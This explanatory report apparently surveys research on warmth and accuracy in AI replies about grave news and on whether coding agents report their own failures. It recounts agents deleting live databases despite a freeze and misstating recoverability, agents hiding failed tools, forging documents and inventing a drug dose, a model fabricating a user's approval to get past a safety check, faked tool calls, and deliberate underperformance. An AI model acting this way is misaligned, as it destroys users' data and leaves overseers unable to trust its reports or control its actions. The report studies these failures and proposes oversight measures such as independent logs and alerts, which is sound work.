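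Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models mostly did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7 points higher. In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Compared with the original models, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, so training on these conversations did not by itself cause the increase in errors.

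Asking a model to be warm, without retraining it, also raised errors in some conditions, but less consistently. The researchers acknowledge that commercial training is more sophisticated than theirs, and that users may rarely combine sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question in one message. However, that combination is common in conversations about grave or distressing news.

### A reply, and what survives it

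Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that Ibrahim and colleagues were wrong to blame warmth. Training a model on new material, whatever its tone, can make the model worse at tasks unlike that material, because it partly loses what it learned before. To test this, they rebuilt the conversation data at a larger scale (15,870 conversations) and trained three models on several versions of it, including one with warm replies and one with the original replies unchanged.

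Training on the unchanged replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, either version lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, by 9 points. Across the three models and the three knowledge tests that both teams used, warm training scored lower than unchanged training four times, higher four times and the same once, so on these figures the warm tone itself did not lower accuracy.

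Forgetting may not fully explain the damage. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for two of their three tests, and a model can pick the right letter but still soften the answer when it writes a paragraph. Ibrahim and colleagues saw the damage in written answers, while results on standard tests looked mostly normal. In the third test by Shi and colleagues, which required written answers, warm training did worse than unchanged training in two of three models. The comparison also used ordinary questions, so it does not explain why sadness widened the gap. Forgetting also does not explain why the cold versions in the earlier study held up.

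Forgetting is an even less likely explanation for the results of Shi and colleagues' own experiments with instructions, because an instruction doesn't retrain the model. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to be warm in every reply halved its score on a medical reasoning test, from 0.434 to 0.217. The same instruction raised its mathematics score from 0.390 to 0.646, perhaps because the instruction was long and detailed enough to help the model work through the problem. GPT-4o-mini got worse at mathematics as the researchers asked for more warmth.

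Their most useful result concerns warmth that doesn't suit the subject. They made two versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that were closer to the tasks in the tests. One version was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the subject: direct for mathematics and law, firm where a user was pushing for agreement, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. The table shows scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise presents as true.

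| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller gaps could be chance. But when Shi and colleagues used the larger set of conversations, the matched tone also beat uniform warmth on MASK in all three models. With that set, however, the matched-tone models scored well below the warm ones on a test of counselling replies. All versions still tended to agree with users. At best, Llama resisted in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

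Despite their titles, the two papers have similar implications for developers. Warmth does not have to make a model less accurate, but using a warm tone for everything is unwise. Matching tone to subject is also difficult with grave news, because a biopsy report raises medical and emotional questions at the same time. A system that sorts each message into a single category would answer case B in either a clinical tone or a friendly one.

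A developer could check for the problem by giving the assistant the same pathology report with a neutral question, then with a question from a frightened user, and then with one from a frightened user who is sure it is a cyst. The replies should differ in wording but give the same diagnosis, the same uncertainty and the same advice to call the doctor.

### When the voice contradicts the words

In speech, tone also depends on pitch, pace and loudness, and any of these can make a carefully worded sentence sound wrong. "She writes that your brother died last night" sounds callous in the bright, rising voice used for a weather forecast.

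Part of the problem is how some products are built. The Model Spec describes a standard voice mode in which one system writes the reply and a separate one reads it aloud. The second system receives only the words unless the first also passes on instructions about delivery. In the advanced mode, a single model takes in and produces sound. OpenAI wants the voice to be "contextually emotive", as if a person were speaking.

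A more expressive voice can also express the wrong thing. OpenAI said its June 2025 update to the advanced mode would bring subtler intonation and better expression of emotions, including empathy and sarcasm. The company also listed known faults, including unexpected changes in tone and pitch and, rarely, stray sounds resembling adverts or background music. These faults are minor in a chat about restaurants, but a burst of music during a death message would be hard to forgive. A product that reads out grave news might therefore do better with a plainer, more predictable voice.

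*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice assistant that adjusts both its words and its delivery to the user's emotion. The assistant represents an emotion as two numbers between −1 and 1: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. It can infer the emotion from the user's speech or receive the numbers from another source, such as a camera that reads facial expressions. The team trained it on about 18,000 artificial exchanges covering 12 emotions.

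They compared it with six other voice models, three of which are shown in the table. An AI judge scored how empathetic the replies were, and people rated how well the emotion in the voice fitted. Higher is better in every column.

| System | User sounds neutral (AI judge) | User sounds emotional (AI judge) | Emotional fit (people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sympatheia | 4.37 | 4.74 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.59 | 4.69 | 3.32 |
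| Kimi-Audio | 3.64 | 4.03 | 2.95 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1.76 | 3.80 | 2.23 |

When the user's feelings were audible, Qwen3-Omni did almost as well as Sympatheia. It did much worse when the user sounded neutral, the situation Sympatheia was designed for. This matters for grave news because people in shock often sound flat. The judge was a version of Qwen3-Omni, and the training data came from related Qwen models, so the human ratings are better evidence.

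Dindar and colleagues also measured how closely the voice followed the intended emotion, using correlations where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sympatheia's average pitch correlated with arousal at 0.40 and its loudness with valence at 0.34. Most of the other systems had much weaker correlations. Sympatheia's speaking rate correlated with arousal at 0.29 but barely with valence (0.01), so even this system did not reliably slow down because a subject was sad.

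A bigger limitation for grave news is that Sympatheia bases its tone on the listener's mood. If the user in case A cheerfully asks for their messages while making breakfast, a system that matches their mood would read out the aunt's email in a cheerful voice. EmoSBench, the benchmark of spoken replies described earlier, also starts from what the user has said. When the user has not yet heard the news, the voice has to follow the content first and then the listener. Sympatheia accepts emotion values from outside, so a developer could try deriving them from the message, but it was trained to treat those values as the user's feelings.

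### A death, a diagnosis and a deletion

A product has to recognise grave news before it can match its tone to it. It could check for deaths, serious illness, violence and major losses before choosing a style, and turn off jokes, emoji, polls and cheerful sounds when it finds one. The check will make mistakes, such as treating "my phone died" as a bereavement. It should still lean towards caution, because a user may remember a cheerful note about a brother's death for years but will hardly mind a needlessly sober one about a phone.

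For the death in case A, the assistant should be quiet and brief, express sympathy once, and not try to lift the user's mood. The whole summary has to match that tone, because the user would see a shoe sale described with three exclamation marks on the same screen as the sober note about the aunt's message. If the assistant reads the news aloud, it should use a lower, steadier voice, say the name clearly, and pause afterward. It should also take the death into account for a while. If the user asks for a recipe that evening, the assistant should give a plain, helpful answer, since "Yum, great choice!" would be jarring. If the user makes a dark joke, the assistant can follow their lead, but it should not make the first one.

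The assistant can be warmer when giving the diagnosis in case B, as long as it shows warmth by attending to this particular person. "You were expecting a cyst, so this must be a shock" refers to something the user wrote. "I'm here for you every step of the way" could be said to anyone, and it promises something a chatbot can't do. Any hope in the reply should come from a fact, such as a treatment that can often control the disease. The risk that Ibrahim and colleagues describe is greatest when the user sounds sad and clings to a milder explanation, so the assistant should then repeat the finding gently, without changing it.

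For the deletion in case C, the Model Spec's default of sounding "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend" is close to right. The employee needs to hear that the matter is serious and that a decision is needed, without jokes or the self-abasement of the PocketOS confession. A hushed, mournful voice would also be wrong, because it suggests that nothing more can be done when the data may still be recoverable. A spoken alert should be firm, at a normal pace, and clear enough to act on after one hearing.

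## Whether AI agents report their own failures

The right tone in case C does not help if the agent never mentions the deletion. Two widely reported accidents and several studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how well agents follow rules like OpenAI's on reporting errors.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to Fortune, it deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

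Fortune mentions no warning from the agent before Lemkin questioned it. The agent then wrote that it had run commands without permission, had panicked when its queries came back empty, and had "destroyed months of work in seconds". It also wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He also complained publicly that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports, including a database of about 4,000 fictional people.

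The agent was right that it had deleted the database, but it was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data. That was what he most needed to know, and a more trusting customer might have given up on recovering it. Lemkin told Fortune that, with hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

The grovelling confession mentioned earlier came from Cursor, a coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, Farrant reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. During the outage, car rental businesses could not see their bookings or customer records.

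The agent did not ask for confirmation before deleting anything. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it wrote its confession "when asked to explain itself", and Farrant mentions no earlier report from it. In it, the agent called deleting a database volume "irreversible", and Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but two days after the deletion he confirmed that the company had its data back.

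In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent falsely denied what it had done.

### How far to trust a confession

Confessions like these mix claims about events with claims about causes. An engineer can check the log to see whether an agent ran a command without approval, but the log can't confirm that the agent did so because it "panicked".

The Replit agent did not write that it had panicked until Lemkin asked what had happened. By then, the session record showed empty query results followed by a deletion, and anyone reading it could have come up with the same story, whether or not the empty results contributed to the deletion. Asking for an explanation of a disaster also invites a dramatic answer. And a model will often change its explanation when a user objects, as the Llama chatbot did when a user asked about its missing links.

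In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 339 disputed claims from real coding sessions, in which a user challenged the agent's report and the agent then backed down. In 25 of them, the agent had presented a cause that its evidence did not establish. In one session, an app was playing no sound. A preliminary assessment suggested that a particular audio component might not be receiving the signal, but the agent stated as fact in its final report that the component carried no audio. Later tests bypassed a whole group of components at once, so they could not show which one was at fault.

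A confession may still contain information that an outsider couldn't get from the record. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model confessing in the same session can draw on its internal activity from earlier steps, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't know how much this helps. One way to find out would be to compare a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's.

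To test the panic explanation, an engineer could replay the session many times in a safe copy, sometimes with empty query results and sometimes with normal ones. If the agent deleted the database equally often in both cases, the empty results were probably not the trigger. The company can remove the agent's permission to delete live data without waiting for the answer.

### When the report claims more than the work achieved

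Two incidents are too few to show how often agents hide failures, and both became news partly because the damage was so large. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured concealment in more ordinary tasks. They borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers, and applied it to agents that claim more success in their final report to the user than their actions achieved.

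They define it with a function Φ that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If g is the user's goal, R the final report and τ the full record of what the agent did, upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Φ can only be 0 or 1, so this happens only when the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

The formula also has a gap that matters for case C, where the agent may have done the cleanup it was asked to do and deleted the customer records as a side effect. A judge who checked only whether the cleanup succeeded would give both the record and the report a 1, even if the report left out the deletion. Guo and colleagues' verbal description of upward deception covers unrequested actions that the agent does not report, but the formula misses them unless the goal includes leaving everything else intact.

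The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and added an obstacle to each. They tested 11 models and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. Nobody told the agents to lie or threatened them with punishment.

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
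| The file opens but does not contain the answer | Answering without saying so | 76.4% | 55.0% and 90.0% |
| The file won't open, but a similar one is in the same folder | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90.0% |
| There is no tool for downloading the document | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% and 97.5% |
| The document does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

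In one medical task, an agent searched for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". A few lines later, it gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

Some agents also forged the missing document by writing a file themselves, saving it under the name the user had asked for, and treating it as real. This happened in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and 45% of those where the document did not exist. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting an agent as honest if the file or the reply contained any hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic. It also reported the failure in every task where the document did not exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's work on reducing deception. But it hid a broken file reader in 62.5% of tasks, so what it had learned did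 not carry over to a very similar problem.

Telling agents to be honest made them conceal fewer failures. Guo and colleagues instructed three of the worst-performing models not to guess or simulate results, and to report problems promptly. Across the first two kinds of task, concealment fell from 64% to 25% in DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% in Kimi-K2 and from 78% to 30% in GLM-4.5. The paper's abstract calls these reductions "limited", which is fair only in that a quarter to a half of the failures still went unreported. A firm should give its agents such instructions, but it can't rely on them to protect a customer database.

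### Are newer models more candid?

Companies have since replaced most of those models, and the newer evidence conflicts, in large part because the studies count different things.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 newer models long but feasible jobs with no broken tools. The agents had to review every file in a collection and say how they had scoped the review. One job, for example, was to check a payment service before release. The researchers used the log to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

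An agent that missed a file had done incomplete work, but the researchers called the run misleading only if the agent also claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

To study ordinary use, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions, in addition to the disputed claims, and checked each against the record of the work. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not support it, so some unfaithful claims may have been true by luck.

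Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports the broadest check. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to search episodes from the model's training for final reports that contradicted what the model had done, and designed it to flag only clear-cut cases.

| Study | Out of what | Share with a misleading or unsupported report |
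| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Training episodes, whether or not anything went wrong | 0.18% |
| Yang and colleagues | Real work reports, whether or not anything went wrong | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews in which the agent had missed at least one file | 80.4% |

These figures are compatible, because an agent that rarely fails can have a very low rate of false reports overall and still hide most of its failures. The employee in case C wants to know whether they would hear about a deletion after it happened. The most relevant figure for that is the share of failures that go unreported, which Anthropic's percentage doesn't measure.

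The rate is more useful for comparing models. On a shared set of training environments, it was 0.59% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS agent, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports a much larger improvement on a test of whether models summarise coding work honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

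Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, which misled users in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or about 75%. Perhaps the difference is that failed coding work often leaves an error message to report, while nothing in the log draws attention to a file the agent never opened. A good score on one kind of failure is weak evidence of a good score on another, as GPT-5's results already suggested.

More capable models in the same family were not clearly more honest about incomplete reviews. Rates of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers designed the scenarios to be demanding and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, so the percentages would probably differ for other work.

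The false reports also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed more (77%), but their users were better off because they knew that someone had to check the files again.

There is less evidence on deletions themselves. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an audit found no undisclosed destructive actions by the final model, but several by Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of Mythos. In a separate test of destructive behaviour in live systems, the new model failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI likewise says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as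 ones that lose data. If agents destroy less, they will have less to report, but employees who have come to expect no accidents may also check for them less carefully.

OpenAI's published compliance tests don't yet show whether an agent would follow the rule on reporting side effects, because they cover only text conversations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short prompts that test how well models follow the Model Spec. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87% of them. OpenAI plans to add agentic settings and says that it measures those internally for now.

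### Paying a model to confess

If training teaches models to make their work look good, one remedy is to require a second report and reward it differently. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered a user, a system message prompted it to write a confession. The model had to list every instruction its answer should have followed, report, with evidence, whether the answer had followed each one, and note any doubts or difficult judgements.

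A separate program scored the model's confession for honesty alone. This score never affected the reward for the original answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting it had cheated. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and keep what they gained from the offense.

They expect training to favor honest confessions because telling the truth is usually easier than lying convincingly. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. A model trained to pass will learn the trick. If the model is then asked whether it cheated, a denial might also fool the scorer half the time. But the model can prove it used the trick by pointing to the line of code, and if that convinces the scorer more than half the time, admitting the trick earns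 more reward on average.

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a scorer that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, and the scorer often accepted the labels as correct. The same weak scorer judged the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its violations.

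In OpenAI's tests, which it designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. For example, if it had broken its instructions in 30% of cases, it would have failed to confess about 15% of its violations (4.4 ÷ 30).

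OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power. Most of the confessions' misses came when the model was confused or had not noticed its mistake. This limitation matters for grave news because an agent can do serious damage without realizing it. The PocketOS agent thought it was deleting something in a test environment, so even a perfectly honest agent could not have reported the mistake until it learned otherwise.

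In one of the follow-up tests by Barak and colleagues, training seemed to make confessions worse. The model read that developers would not release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit. As in the Replit confession, a model may admit what it did and still leave out the reason or get it wrong.

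Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly when asked to confess but not raise a problem it wasn't asked about. In case C, if the agent were asked only whether it had removed the duplicates, its confession could leave out the customer records. The request should therefore include a general question, such as "What did you change or delete that the user did not ask you to?"

A confession also has to reach the person who suffered the loss. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a way to monitor and diagnose models, and a confession does not change the original answer. If the agent tells the employee that the cleanup went well and admits the deletion only in a separate report to its developer, the confession does not help the firm until the developer passes it on.

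### Why agents hide failures

Of the possible causes, output format has the best evidence, because Guo and colleagues changed only the format of the task. Many of their tasks required the agent to choose from a list of options or reply with only structured data. When they removed that requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% in Kimi-K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5. An agent that may answer only A, B, C or D cannot report that the file wouldn't open. Developers like strict formats because other software can read them, and they could keep that advantage by adding a required field for problems.

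Giving the agent another task after the failure had a smaller effect. Some tests asked the agent to download a document and then analyse it. Without the analysis, the share of agents that hid the failed download fell by 20 percentage points for DeepSeek, 14 for Kimi and 2.5 for GLM. Agents may stay silent about the download because the second task gives them something successful to report, but the results can't confirm this.

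The explanation researchers discuss most is that agents are rewarded for appearing to succeed. The person or program grading an agent's work often checks only the final message, or gives one score to the whole job. An agent that admits it left four files unread may then score lower than one that claims to have covered everything. Smyth and colleagues favour this explanation but say they did not test it. They cite OpenAI's account that an older model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

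Yang and colleagues describe a model called Qwen-AgentWorld, trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest a more innocent explanation. If a model can easily finish all its training tasks, doing the work and saying "done" always go together, so the model can't learn from training which of the two matters. The difference appears only later, when a job is so tedious that the model stops early.

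OpenAI tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and they still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. This suggests that training on impossible tasks may not extend to possible tasks that an agent leaves unfinished. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows how those models would have behaved without it.

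An agent might also forget what it did. A long job can produce more text than a model can process at once, and some products then replace the older parts with a summary, which could leave out a deletion. Smyth and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the total size of the files in each scenario within every model's limit. Misleading reports still appeared, so lost context can't be the whole explanation. It may still matter in longer jobs, and Anthropic lists very long sessions and this kind of summarising among the areas its audits cover less well.

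Information can also get lost between agents. Many products let a main agent hand parts of a job to other agents and then combine their reports. When Smyth and colleagues required this, agents opened more of the files. But among the Claude models, the reviews that were still incomplete were more often misleading than when one agent did everything. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. If a helper agent deleted the records in case C, the agent that writes to the employee may have only the helper's report of success.

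The idea that agents imitate human excuses has the least support. People suggest it because models learn from text in which people say that they panicked or were only trying to help, and the Replit agent wrote something very similar. Guo and colleagues compare agents to employees who hide failures from a manager, but none of the studies here tests whether models learned the behaviour from such people. Imitation could explain the wording of an excuse without explaining why the agent did not report the failure.

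### Records the agent does not write

Users catch false reports, usually by running into the problem. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent submitted a fix for a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy". The healthy status belonged to the previous version, and the new one had not started. In the disputed cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time, although the median time was under 6 minutes. Such a delay is a nuisance when a website has a bug, but it could make the loss of deleted records permanent if a system is overwriting them.

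A better arrangement doesn't depend on the agent's honesty at all. In case C, the database itself could send an alert when an unusual number of records disappears:

> The customer table fell from 48,210 records to 0 at 14:02. The account used by your cleanup agent ran the command. No person approved it. You can press here to stop all other systems from writing to this database.

Software can send an alert about a mass deletion within seconds, before the agent reports on its work. The alert should go to the employee and a second person, in case one of them is away. It can't explain why the deletion happened or whether anyone can undo it. It also needs a threshold for how many deletions trigger it, and an agent that deletes a few records at a time, or replaces real customers with invented ones, could stay below that threshold. The firm could catch some of these changes by regularly comparing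 a sample of the live records with a recent backup.

The firm should store these records where the agent can't alter them, because a log the agent can edit is no more reliable than the agent's own report. Smyth and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face.

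Anthropic found similar problems on a much smaller scale when it monitored use by its own staff. In one case, Fable 5.1 tried to delete a running job to free up computing power, and a safety check required the user's explicit approval. The model made up a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. In another case, the model was counting alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it had also made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count. Anthropic describes such behaviour as rare or very rare, at less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Still, an approval should come from a button that the person presses, and the software that sends an alert should track whether anybody has replied.

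Logs are long, and most employees won't read one, but another model can compare the agent's report with the log and point out claims that don't match. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, and tested it on 2,356 claims from real reports. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were right. The same underlying model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector did better because the researchers told it what to look for, such as a real test result from a different version of the program.

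However, this checker starts with the claims in a report, so it could miss actions the report leaves out. If the agent writes only "I removed 214 duplicate entries", that sentence may be true, and the checker could approve it. A tool for grave news would also have to search the log for deletions, payments and sent messages, and check whether the report mentions each one.

After the alert, the employee has several questions, and the agent is not the best source for all of them.

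| What the employee needs to know | Where to look first | What the agent can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which command did the damage? | The log, stored outside the agent's control | Where in the log to look |
| What is missing? | A comparison with the newest backup | What it believed it was deleting |
| Did anyone approve it? | The approval system's own record | The instruction it was relying on |
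| Can anyone recover the data? | The database provider, or a trial restoration on a separate machine | Places where copies may exist |
| Why did it happen? | Repeated trials in a safe copy | A possible explanation to test |

Replit's customer would have needed the row on recovery. The agent's answer about recovery was confident but wrong, and a trial restoration would have shown the correct one.

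People at home rarely have logs to check or a database provider to call. If an assistant erases the only photographs of someone's dead parent, the storage service is the obvious second source of information about the loss. It could keep deleted files for 30 days regardless of the assistant's instructions, and send the user its own notice with a button to restore them. The user would then learn of the deletion even if the assistant didn't report it.
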